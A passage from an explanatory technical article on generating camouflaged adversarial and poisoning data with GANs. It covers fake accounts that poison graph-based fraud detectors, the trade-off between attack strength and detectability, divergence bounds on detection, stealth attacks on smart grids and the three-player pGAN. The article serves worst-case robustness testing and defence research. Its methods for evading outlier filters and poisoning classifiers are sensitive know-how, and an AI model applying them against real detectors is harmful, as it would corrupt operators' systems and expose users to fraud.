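# Generating camouflaged adversarial data with generative adversarial networks: attack strength and resemblance to genuine data

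## What is camouflaged adversarial data, and how can a generative adversarial network produce it?

Adversarial data are inputs or training examples made to cause errors in a machine-learning model. They are camouflaged when they also resemble genuine data closely enough to pass a detector, which is any method a defender uses to identify suspicious data. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other, can produce camouflaged adversarial data. The generator turns random numbers into artificial data, and the discriminator learns to distinguish that data from genuine data.

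Someone who wants to defeat the model that a social network or online marketplace uses to find fraudulent accounts could break into existing accounts and change what they post and whom they follow, but that is slow and expensive, whereas registering new accounts is cheap. *Camouflaged Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes an attack that adds fake accounts. The operator trains the fraud classifier on the whole network, including the fake accounts, and the classifier then makes errors on accounts that the attacker never touched. If fake accounts are designed only for damage, their features usually lie so far from everyone else's that a simple outlier detector removes them. Jiang and colleagues therefore required the fake accounts' features to follow a distribution similar but not identical to the genuine one. The new links had to carry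 the harm into the network while staying about as sparse as ordinary links, and the fake accounts had to make up less than one percent of all accounts.

Current work on defence takes a similar view of camouflage. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) describes a detector that learns only from accounts presumed honest because they have drawn no abuse report after a waiting period. One attack it considers, "relation camouflage", disguises an account through its links instead of its contents. The new account keeps the features typical of fraud but links to the ten best-connected legitimate accounts, so that its surroundings look partly genuine.

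### How one account affects the label of another

The classifier in the marketplace example is a graph neural network (GNN), a model that classifies the nodes of a network by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) described many such models in a common form called message passing, in which each node repeatedly adds up messages from its neighbours and uses the sum to update its own state. In the version proposed in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), a node also sends a message to itself, and node $j$'s message to node $i$ is its current value multiplied by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d$ is a node's number of links plus one. The model then multiplies the total by a learned weight and applies a simple non-linear function, but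 both can be ignored here because the weight is set to 1 and no values are negative. Suppose accounts A and B belong to fraudsters, are linked to each other and each have the feature value 1, for scam-like messages, and suppose the model flags any final value above 0.8. Both have $d = 2$, so each ends the round at $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, and the model flags both. If a new account C, with the value 0, links to B, B's $d$ rises to 3 and its value after one round is $\tfrac13 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt6} + 0 \approx 0.74$, below the threshold. After a second round, A's value falls to about 0.76, so the model no longer flags A either, even though A has no link to C.

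### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

In that example the model's weights stayed fixed while C altered the values passing through it. This is an evasion attack, which targets a trained model through the inputs it receives in use. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey, describes a very similar attack in which the attacker places a single crafted account beside an existing fake one so that both evade detection. If C had been in the network when the operator trained the model, C could have changed the weights too. A poisoning attack adds or changes training data so that the resulting model performs badly. After an evasion attack the model still works on ordinary inputs, whereas a poisoned model can fail on inputs that nobody has tampered with. The attacker may want the poisoned model to fail everywhere, which Jiang and colleagues call a global attack, or only to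 assign certain nodes to a class chosen in advance, which they call a target attack.

The model under attack is called the victim model. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attackers by how much they know about it. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, and might know the architecture but not the learned parameters, or have data from the same distribution as the training set.

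Attackers who lack white-box access to a victim model often train a surrogate, a substitute model whose internals they can inspect. They craft adversarial data against the surrogate and count on the attack transferring to the victim. It often does, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that attributes successful transfer to the victim's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

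Jiang and colleagues present their attack as more practical than earlier ones because it leaves the original accounts and links unchanged. The attacker still needs considerable access to read existing accounts, because the generator learns to imitate them by comparison with the original graph. The generator also uses gradients from the victim GNN, which show how a small change in the input would change the GNN's error.

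It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution over inputs. A defender who can collect samples from that distribution can train on them. If the attacker adapts to each new model, the defender has no fixed distribution to train on.

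### A changed example and a new one

Much of the research on evasion concerns small changes. The attacker starts from a genuine image, alters its pixels slightly, and keeps the total alteration within a budget. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, state this exactly. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's label for an image $x$ and $o(x)$ the correct label, the one a human would give. A perturbation-based adversarial example is an image $x$ for which some test image $x'$ exists such that

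$$\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x).$$

In words, the classifier mislabels $x$, even though $x$ lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of a correctly classified image and still shows the same thing. Attacks that edit an existing graph can have similar budgets, which limit how far the altered link table and feature table may each depart from the original.

The perturbation budget keeps the change hard to notice and makes it safe to assume that the correct label has not changed. Song and colleagues drop the budget and define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image for which $o(x) \ne f(x)$, which includes every perturbation-based example as well as others. In their stop sign example, an attacker can put stickers on an existing sign or manufacture a new one, which has no original to be close to. The new sign has a different font and size,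 and people still read it as a stop sign but the classifier does not.

A newly registered account is in the same position. The attacker needs it to look like a plausible draw from the population of accounts. Distance to the nearest genuine account is the wrong test for this, since a real new user need not be a near copy of an existing one. Gilmer and Adams's classification of attacks has a category close to this, the "non-suspicious input", where the attacker may produce anything that a human would take for real. Fake accounts, however, are more often checked by a statistical filter. Resemblance to a population is also a property of the whole batch. Twenty copies of the most ordinary account on the network would each look normal, but together they would look very odd. Distributional fidelity is the degree to which the distribution of the generated data matches that of the genuine data, and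 GANs are useful to an attacker because training one increases it.

### What a GAN measures

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method with no attack in mind, as a way of learning to produce realistic samples. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Let $p$ be the distribution of genuine data and $q$ the distribution of what the generator produces. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into a data point $G(z)$, and the discriminator $D$ gives each point $x$ a number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is genuine. Training seeks

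$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The discriminator's parameters change so as to raise $V$, which rewards high scores for genuine points and low scores for generated ones. The generator's parameters change so as to lower it.

For any fixed generator one can write down the best possible discriminator. At a single point $x$ the quantity to maximise is $p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))$, and the maximum lies at

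$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

This is the share of genuine points among all the points at $x$, if genuine and generated data are equally numerous. Suppose half of the genuine accounts on a network are personal and half are businesses, while the generator makes 80% personal accounts and 20% businesses. If genuine and generated accounts differ in no other way, the best discriminator scores a personal account at $0.5/1.3 \approx 0.38$ and a business at $0.5/0.7 \approx 0.71$.

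Putting $D^*$ back into the objective shows what the generator is minimising:

$$\max_D V(D,G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The last term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. To compute it, take the even mixture $m = (p+q)/2$ and average how far $p$ and $q$ each depart from it:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\right] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}\right].$$

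It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it reaches its maximum, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, when they do not overlap. For the 80/20 generator it is about 0.05. At zero, the best discriminator assigns every point a probability of one half, so it can only guess. The ideal GAN therefore reduces the difference between populations, which is the kind of difference that matters for a new account. It never compares a generated point with a particular original.

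Real training falls short of this because it doesn't meet the proof's assumptions, which are networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum before each change to the generator. In practice, the two networks take turns, training for one or a few steps each. Early on, when the generated data are poor, the discriminator gives them scores so close to zero that $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ hardly responds to small changes in the generator, so Goodfellow and colleagues recommend training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

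Mode collapse, called "the Helvetica scenario" in the 2014 paper, is a more serious failure for camouflage. The generator maps many random inputs to the same output and loses the variety of the genuine data. If the generator in the example made only personal accounts, each would still be of a common type, but the divergence would rise from 0.05 to about 0.22. A detector that examines accounts one at a time might pass them all, while one that looks for clusters of near-duplicates could catch them.

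Optimal transport is another way to compare populations, besides using a discriminator. It measures roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of features into the other. *JANUS* (2025) uses this method, and it also treats faking nodes as learning the distribution of the original graph.

### Adding a reward for harm

An ordinary GAN produces imitations, and a perfect imitation of honest accounts would just be more honest-looking accounts. To make the output adversarial, researchers add a second term to the generator's objective. In generic form,

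$$\min_G \max_D \; \alpha\,V(D,G) - (1-\alpha)\,H(G),$$

where $H(G)$ is the harm that the generated data do to the victim model and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fidelity weight, which sets how much resemblance counts against attack strength. With the best discriminator in place, the generator is minimising $2\alpha\,\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q) - (1-\alpha)H(G)$, apart from a constant. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary GAN. At $\alpha = 0$ the generator pursues harm alone and nothing holds its output near the genuine data.

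The form of $H$ depends on the attack. For evasion, it can be a fixed victim's error on the generated inputs, measured against their correct labels. Poisoning is harder because the harm appears only after the victim has trained on the generated data, and every change to the generator changes the resulting model. An exact solution requires nesting one optimisation inside another, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) avoids the nesting by training a classifier alongside the generator and discriminator, as a third player. When the attacker does not know the victim, a surrogate replaces it in $H$.

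Not every method has this form. Jiang and colleagues add the two losses with no explicit fidelity weight, so the balance depends on the scales of the losses. Song and colleagues first train their GAN on genuine images, then search its possible outputs for images that the victim misclassifies. Even when two methods both have an $\alpha$, its values are not necessarily comparable, since $H$ may be in different units.

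The second term also changes how to tell when training has finished. Training an ordinary GAN ideally ends when the discriminator can do no better than guess. Muñoz-González and colleagues expect the discriminator's accuracy in their system to stay above one half, because the generator is supposed to settle on a distribution somewhat different from the genuine one. This accuracy also doesn't measure camouflage in use, because the discriminator belongs to the attacker, and the defender's detector may examine features, links or timing that the discriminator did not use.

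### Why research groups build such attacks

Researchers usually generate camouflaged adversarial data for worst-case testing. Vassilev and colleagues note that white-box attacks in general rest on a very strong assumption, that the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and are mainly useful for testing how a system and its defences hold up against the worst adversary. Such a test should include camouflaged data because crude poisoning makes defences look better than they are. If the attack points are all outliers, a filter that removes outliers will appear to solve the problem. An adjustable fidelity weight lets a tester move from blatant attacks to subtle ones and see where a given filter stops working.

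A worst case should still be one that an attacker might bring about. Gilmer and Adams complained that most of the literature on small perturbations studied abstract games unconnected to any particular security problem, and they asked researchers to specify what the attacker wants and is able to do. The fake-account case meets that standard fairly well, since attackers can register accounts. It is less clear whether they would bother to train a GAN first. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which attackers evaded it by cropping, masking and blurring images, without using optimisation.

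## Why does a stronger attack usually look less like genuine data?

The fidelity weight is needed because the most harmful data usually looks the least ordinary. In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) found that standard outlier detectors immediately picked out the points produced by an existing poisoning attack that aims only at damage. They then added a penalty that made the points less conspicuous but also less damaging.

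### Poisoning a model that selects features

The victim model was LASSO, a form of linear regression whose training penalises the absolute size of each weight. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so LASSO effectively selects features. The original attack, by Xiao and colleagues, adds a training point that makes LASSO select features badly. $W$ is the resulting model's loss, including the weight penalty. The attack repeatedly retrains the model and moves the point in the direction that raises $W$ fastest.

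When Frederickson and colleagues ran this attack on two-dimensional toy data, the point moved outwards until it reached the border of the region the attacker allowed. A distant point can have a large error, and therefore a strong influence on a fit that minimises squared error, and nothing in $W$ favours stopping early. The border was arbitrary. Pixel values have a natural range, but the count of a word in an email has no upper limit. A wider border makes the attack stronger but also more conspicuous.

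They replaced the hand-drawn border with a penalty:

$$\max_{x_c}\; W(x_c) - \phi\,\Lambda(x_c).$$

Here $x_c$ is the attack point, $\Lambda$ measures how much it looks like an outlier, and $\phi$ serves as the fidelity weight. The experiments used a very crude $\Lambda$, which was zero if the nearest genuine point lay within a distance $d$ and infinite otherwise, so $d$ controlled the trade-off instead of $\phi$. A smoother penalty, based on the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, worked poorly because the identity of that neighbour changes abruptly and the attack point kept getting stuck.

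Frederickson and colleagues tested the attacks on three public datasets: word and character frequencies in spam and ordinary email, applications to a Japanese credit company, and the votes of 435 members of the US House of Representatives in 1984. For each dataset, they mixed two attack points with 40 genuine ones and ran four outlier detectors. Three of the four gave the original attack's points the highest outlier scores on every dataset. With the penalty, and $d$ set to 1 after scaling every feature to a standard deviation of 1, the attack points rarely had the highest scores, and most scored well below many genuine points. The outlier scores generally rose as $d$ increased from 0 to 10.

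These tests measured how conspicuous the attack points were and used the permitted distance as a proxy for their strength. The accuracy figures come only from the toy data, which had 50 genuine points and one attack point. Without a filter, the attack point cut accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the defender discarded any new point lying further than 1, 3 or 5 from its nearest neighbour, accuracy fell only to 94.1%, 94.2% and 93.9%. The filter therefore prevented about three quarters of the damage at all three thresholds. However, the attacker's penalty used the same distance rule as the defender's filter, so the attack worked fully up to the threshold and not at all beyond it. An attacker who has to guess the rule is at a disadvantage. A strict filter also rejects genuine data when the population changes over time.

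### The least divergence for a given amount of harm

The conflict does not depend on LASSO or on a distance rule. Let $s(x)$ be an attack score, the harm that a generated point $x$ does, and suppose that the harm of a batch is the average score of its points. That is accurate for evasion of a fixed victim. For poisoning it is an approximation, because the effect of one training point depends on the others. As the penalty, take the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the generated distribution $q$ from the genuine distribution $p$:

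$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if the generator produces things that never occur in the genuine data. With a fidelity weight $\alpha$, minimising $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ is the same as maximising

$$t\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad t = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

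A larger $t$ means that harm counts for more. The best generator multiplies the genuine density by a factor that grows exponentially with harm:

$$q_t(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{t s(x)}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[e^{t s(x)}\right].$$

To see why, solve this formula for $p$ and substitute the result into the divergence. For every possible $q$,

$$t\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \log Z_t - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_t).$$

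Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $q = q_t$. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof and also shows that among all distributions with the same average score as $q_t$, none diverges less from $p$ than $q_t$ does. Changing $t$ therefore traces the best trade-off any generator could achieve. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) applies the formula to tuning language models towards a reward, and credits it to work by Kullback and Khairat in 1966 and Csiszár in 1975.

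As an invented example, suppose each account on a network has a single feature with the standard normal distribution $p = N(0,1)$, and its harm equals that feature, so $s(x) = x$. Then $q_t$ is proportional to $e^{-x^2/2 + tx}$, which is the normal distribution $N(t,1)$. The average harm increases by $t$ and the divergence from $p$ is $t^2/2$, so doubling the increase in harm quadruples the divergence.

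If the victim is only half as sensitive, with $s(x) = x/2$, the same gain requires four times the divergence. This fits Frederickson and colleagues' argument that attacks on robust models are easier to detect, though they did not measure this. They cite an earlier attack on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, which produced visibly wrong digits, and contrast it with attacks on deep networks, which can be very hard to spot.

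The formula also requires $Z_t$ to be finite. If harm grows with the square of the distance, as it can under a squared-error loss, we can set $s(x) = x^2$, and $Z_t$ is infinite for every $t \ge 1/2$. The objective then has no best solution, and the attack can keep improving by moving further out, despite the penalty.

### What the best detector can do

The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ limits how well any detector can classify a single point. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to the same set of outcomes. The points a detector flags form one such set, so its true-positive rate (the share of generated points it flags) exceeds its false-positive rate (the share of genuine points it flags) by at most $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this bound to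 machine-written text and notes that a detector reaches it by flagging every point that is more probable under $q$ than under $p$. If genuine and generated points are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains.

In the example of the accounts, the total variation is 0.20 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.68 at $t = 2$. When it is 0.20, the best detector flags every account above 0.25, which catches 60% of the fakes but also flags 40% of the genuine accounts. Even this performance requires exact knowledge of both distributions, an assumption that *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) singles out in the earlier results on text. A real defender has to estimate $p$ and may know nothing about $q$.

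By Pinsker's inequality, which *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) uses for the same problem, total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. In the example, this bound is 0.25 at $t = 0.5$, close to the true 0.20, but at $t = 2$ it is 1, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. A small KL divergence guarantees good camouflage, but a few absurd points in an otherwise ordinary batch can make the divergence large, so a large value doesn't guarantee detection.

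Fake data is easier to detect when the defender can judge many points together. Chakraborty and colleagues show that for independent samples the total variation approaches 1 exponentially fast as their number grows, provided the two distributions differ at all. If the total variation for one sample is a small $\delta$, the number of samples needed for reliable detection grows as $1/\delta^2$. For example, if 20 accounts at $t = 0.5$ are either all fake or all genuine, the best test uses their average, which shifts by 0.5 while its standard deviation shrinks to $1/\sqrt{20}$. This is equivalent to judging a single account at $t = 2.24$, so the total variation rises from 0.20 to about 0.74.

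An attacker can respond by making each account milder. To hold the total variation of a whole batch of $n$ accounts at 0.20, $t$ has to fall as $1/\sqrt n$, so the total harm $nt$ grows only as $\sqrt n$. A hundred accounts then do ten times the harm of one. Hidden radio messages follow the same square-root law. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) proves that a sender can pass on the order of $\sqrt n$ bits in $n$ uses of a noisy channel while keeping an eavesdropper unsure whether anything was sent.

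All this assumes the defender knows which accounts belong together. If the 20 fakes at $t = 0.5$ are scattered among 1,980 genuine accounts, they move the overall average by only 0.22 of its standard deviation, and a test of that average does little better than chance. Adding more fakes can still make an attack easier to detect. *Pick your Poison* (2023) starts from the hypothesis that adding more poisoned images makes an attack both more effective and more detectable. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a patch-based attack with an effectiveness of 0.93 had a detectability of 0.96.

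### Harm that survives a filter

Without a defence, attack strength in the example always rises with $t$. The table below shows what happens when the operator removes every account above 1.645, including 5% of the genuine accounts. The last column averages the gain over all the fakes the attacker submitted, counting each removed fake as zero.

| $t$ | Fidelity weight $\alpha$ | Gain without filter | KL divergence | Total variation | Fakes that survive | Gain after filter |
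|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 87% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 74% | 0.42 |
| 1.3 | 0.43 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 63% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.68 | 36% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3 | 4.50 | 0.87 | 9% | 0.10 |

A middle setting is best for the attacker. At $t = 3$, each surviving fake does more harm than at $t = 1.3$, but the filter removes more than nine in ten fakes. Sweeping the fidelity weight, as Muñoz-González and colleagues did with their three-player GAN, is one way to look for the best setting. An attacker who knew the exact cut-off could do better by placing every account just below 1.645. However, a defender who compares accounts with one another would then detect the attack, because the fake accounts would be nearly identical.

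Experiments on real data show the same reversal once a defence is in place. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, maximise $\alpha L - (1-\alpha)R$, where $L$ is the victim's error, $R$ is the risk of detection, and $\alpha$ is the weight on harm rather than fidelity. They poisoned regression models on four datasets, including loan interest rates and house prices. Against undefended linear models, error rose with the weight on harm. In a synthetic example, TRIM, a defence that keeps the subset of the training data with the lowest error, easily removed the points from an attack optimised only for harm. At a harm weight of 0.4, it missed the poisoned points, which still shifted the fitted line.

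At a harm weight of 0.1, most of the defences made linear models perform worse than they did with no defence. A filter that removes points with large errors can discard unusual but genuine points and keep the poisoned ones. The attacker in these experiments knew the training data and the model but not the defence. Attacks designed only to cause harm also sometimes succeeded, as some defences stopped helping once poisoned points exceeded roughly 15% of the data.

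Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also found that the scales of the two terms matter. Before they normalised the terms, the detection term was so much larger that a slight change in the weight moved poisoned points from far outside the genuine data to well inside it. Equal changes in a fidelity weight therefore don't necessarily produce equal changes in camouflage.

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer et al., 2022) sets a limit on divergence instead of a weight. The attacker alters what a trained agent observes while the agent controls a simulated machine, such as a cart balancing a pole. The attacker must keep the KL divergence between normal and attacked sequences of observations and actions below a threshold. Conventional attacks did more harm in the four test environments when detection was ignored, but a detector tuned to a 3% false-alarm rate caught nearly all of them. When the researchers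 counted detected attacks as failures, the divergence-limited attacks did the most harm on average.

### What changes with a GAN's penalty

A GAN penalises the generator through the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) instead of the KL divergence. At the best solution, a slight increase in $q(x)$ must change the penalty and the reward by amounts that balance, apart from a constant that keeps the total probability at 1. The slope of $2\,\mathrm{JSD}$ with respect to $q(x)$ is $\log\frac{2q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$. The same expression appears in *Beyond Reverse KL* by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), which compares penalties for tuning language models. Since $q/(p+q)$ is one minus the best discriminator's score $D^*$, the balance gives

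$$1 - D^*(x) = e^{t s(x) + c},$$

where $c$ is the constant. The probability that the discriminator assigns to a point being fake grows exponentially with the point's harm. That probability cannot exceed 1, however, so if $s$ has no upper limit, no value of $c$ works and the objective has no best solution. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives a similar condition for a whole family of penalties: where the penalty's slope has a ceiling, the constant has to be set according to the largest reward, which must therefore be finite.

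This is because Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, so even data with nothing in common with the genuine data incur a penalty of only $1.39\alpha$. In the accounts example, with a seemingly safe fidelity weight of 0.9, moving every fake 13 standard deviations away adds at most 1.25 to the penalty and 1.3 to the attack reward. Under the KL penalty, the same move would add 76 to the penalty. The objective allows this distant solution, but gradient training may never find it, since among shifted normal distributions there is also a local optimum at a shift of about 0.2.

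Many attack rewards have a ceiling, for example when $s$ is the probability of an error, but a limited reward can still draw a GAN away from the genuine data. Suppose harm is 0 for every input that occurs in the genuine data and 1 for some kind of input that never does. Under the GAN penalty, the best generator starts to produce the harmful inputs once the fidelity weight falls below 0.59, and at a weight of 0.5 they make up 42% of its output. Under the KL penalty, the best generator never produces them at any positive fidelity weight.

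Goodfellow and colleagues recommended an alternative generator loss, which maximises $\log D(G(z))$. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves that, with the best discriminator, a training step on this loss follows the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q)$. The KL term has no upper bound, so it pulls distant fakes back much more strongly. It also barely penalises leaving out whole kinds of genuine data, so it does little to prevent mode collapse.

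### Stealth attacks on power grids

Researchers in information theory reached a similar objective without neural networks. A grid operator estimates quantities such as voltage angles, which form the state $X$, from sensor readings $Y = HX + Z$, where the matrix $H$ describes the grid and $Z$ is sensor noise. In *Stealth Attacks on the Smart Grid* by Sun, Esnaola and colleagues (2018), the attacker adds random values to the readings, turning $Y$ into $Y_A$, and chooses their distribution to minimise

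$$I(X;Y_A) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{Y_A}\,\|\,P_Y).$$

The first term is mutual information, which measures how much the corrupted readings still reveal about the state. The second is the same KL penalty as above, with a weight $\lambda$ of at least 1. Sun and colleagues justify the penalty with the Chernoff-Stein lemma. By this lemma, the best test's chance of missing an attack falls exponentially as an operator collects more sets of readings, at a rate equal to the KL divergence.

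If all the quantities are normally distributed, the best normally distributed attack has covariance $\frac1\lambda H\Sigma H^{\mathsf T}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the state. The added noise varies in the same pattern as the genuine signal, with the covariance divided by $\lambda$. The attacker needs to know the grid and its usual statistics, but not its state at any given moment.

For an imaginary grid with one sensor, whose signal has ten times the variance of its noise, the formulas give a 73% loss of the information in the reading and a KL divergence of 0.131 at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 2$ the loss is still 59%, but the divergence falls to 0.040. At $\lambda = 10$ the loss is 25% and the divergence is 0.002. The attacker's first gains in stealth therefore reduce the attack's strength only a little. In simulations of standard test grids with 30 and 118 nodes, Sun and colleagues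 also found that detection falls and the operator recovers more information as $\lambda$ rises. They introduced $\lambda$ because earlier work, such as *Information-Theoretic Attacks in the Smart Grid* (2017), gave disruption and stealth equal weight, which led to high detection rates.

This objective measures harm as the information an operator loses, whereas a GAN's objective rewards causing a particular error in a particular victim model. An operator cannot lose more information than the readings contained, so the reward is limited, while a GAN's can grow without limit. The later *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) keeps the penalty on the measurements but measures harm as the KL divergence between the system's states and estimates with and without the attack, which has no upper limit. *An information theoretic vulnerability metric for data integrity attacks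 on smart grids* (2022) measures vulnerability using a version of the attack that corrupts only a few sensors.

### When harm and resemblance do not conflict

The trade-off weakens when some genuine data already cause harm. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of genuine inputs. An attacker who submits only inputs of those kinds makes it fail every time, and each input could have come from an honest user. The total variation distance between the attacker's inputs and genuine inputs is 0.9, so a perfect detector would distinguish them well. But building that detector would require knowing which inputs the classifier gets wrong, and a defender who knew that could correct the errors.

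*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples on the data manifold, roughly the set of images that could occur in the genuine data, are ordinary generalisation errors. In its experiments, more training images reduced both the test error and the success rate of such attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) even reports higher success rates for examples that approximately stay on the manifold than for those that leave it. The manifold of real photographs is unknown, so this comparison depends on how well a generative model or a similar approximation describes it.

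An attack can also do harm by changing the relation between two things when the defender examines only one of them. Franzmeyer and colleagues give an example with zero KL divergence. An environment starts in state A one third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time, and an agent must choose the action that suits the state. The attacker always reports B when the state is A, and reports A half of the time when the state is B. The agent still sees A one third of the time and B two thirds of the time, so no analysis of its observations can reveal the attack, but it chooses the right action only one third of the time. Its average reward falls from 1 to 1/6. An attacker who ignored detection could reduce the reward to 0 by always reporting the wrong state, but the agent would then see A two thirds of the time and B one third of the time.

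An attacker can exploit a similar gap by putting wrong labels on ordinary training inputs. A detector that examines only the inputs finds nothing unusual, although the input-label pairs differ from genuine ones.

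## How does a network with three players generate poisoned training data?

Muñoz-González and colleagues built pGAN, a three-player GAN that generates training examples whose features and labels are slightly mismatched. In their main experiment, it generated images with features of both a 3 and a 5, all labeled 5. A classifier trained on enough of these images starts to misclassify genuine 3s as 5s.

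### The objective and the training steps

The attacker first chooses the label for the poisoned points, here 5. The generator $G$ makes images for that label, and the discriminator $D$ compares them only with genuine 5s. The discriminator's objective $V$ is therefore the ordinary GAN objective, with 5s as the only genuine data. The classifier $C$ represents the victim and trains on genuine images of every class mixed with generated ones. Let $p$ be the distribution of all genuine images and $L_C(x)$ the classifier's loss on an image $x$ with its given label. The classifier's objective is

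$$W(C,G) = -\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[L_C(G(z))] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[L_C(x)]\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the poisoning fraction, the share of generated images in the classifier's training data. The whole system seeks

$$\min_G \max_{D,\,C}\; \alpha V(D,G) + (1-\alpha) W(C,G).$$

$W$ is the classifier's training loss with its sign reversed. The classifier's updates raise $W$, as in ordinary training, while the generator learns to lower it by producing images that the classifier fits badly. With the fidelity weight $\alpha$ at 1, the generator only imitates genuine 5s. With $\alpha$ at 0, only the range of its output layer limits what it can produce.

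The three networks train in turn. In each round the discriminator takes four steps, the classifier four and the generator one, so both opponents have some time to adapt before the generator changes again.

The poisoning fraction $\lambda$ also affects the balance, because the generator's objective gives $V$ the weight $\alpha$ and the loss on generated images the weight $(1-\alpha)\lambda$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $V$ has a third of the combined weight when $\lambda$ is 0.5, but five sixths when $\lambda$ is 0.05. When Muñoz-González and colleagues varied $\lambda$ over roughly this range, the attack was weaker at small values, so they recommend training pGAN with a large $\lambda$ even if the attacker expects to inject few points. In most of their experiments, they set $\lambda$ to 0.9 times the poisoned class's share of the data.

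### A proxy for harm

The attacker wants errors on clean test data, but the generator can change $W$ only through the classifier's loss on the poisoned images. Errors on clean data can rise while this loss falls. Suppose that ten genuine training images share an ambiguous shape, and that eight are 3s and two are 5s. A well-fitted classifier gives this shape a 20% probability of being a 5, so a poisoned image with the same shape and the label 5 has a loss of $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.61$. If the attacker adds ten such images, 12 of the 20 have the label 5, and the classifier's prediction changes to 5. It then misclassifies eight of the ten genuine images instead of two, but the loss on each poisoned image falls to 0.51.

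If the attacker instead adds the ten images to 100 genuine 3s with an unmistakable shape, the loss on the ten images is 2.40. The classifier still classifies the shape as a 3, so the attack does no harm. A high loss on poisoned images can therefore mean that the attack has failed. The discriminator partly corrects for this, since genuine 5s rarely look like unmistakable 3s. It keeps the generator near the boundary between the classes, where false labels can change the classifier's decisions.

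### Bi-level optimisation

An older approach optimises the harm directly. For a set of poisoned points $X_p$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{X_p}\; L_{\text{val}}(w^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^* = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w;\,X \cup X_p),$$

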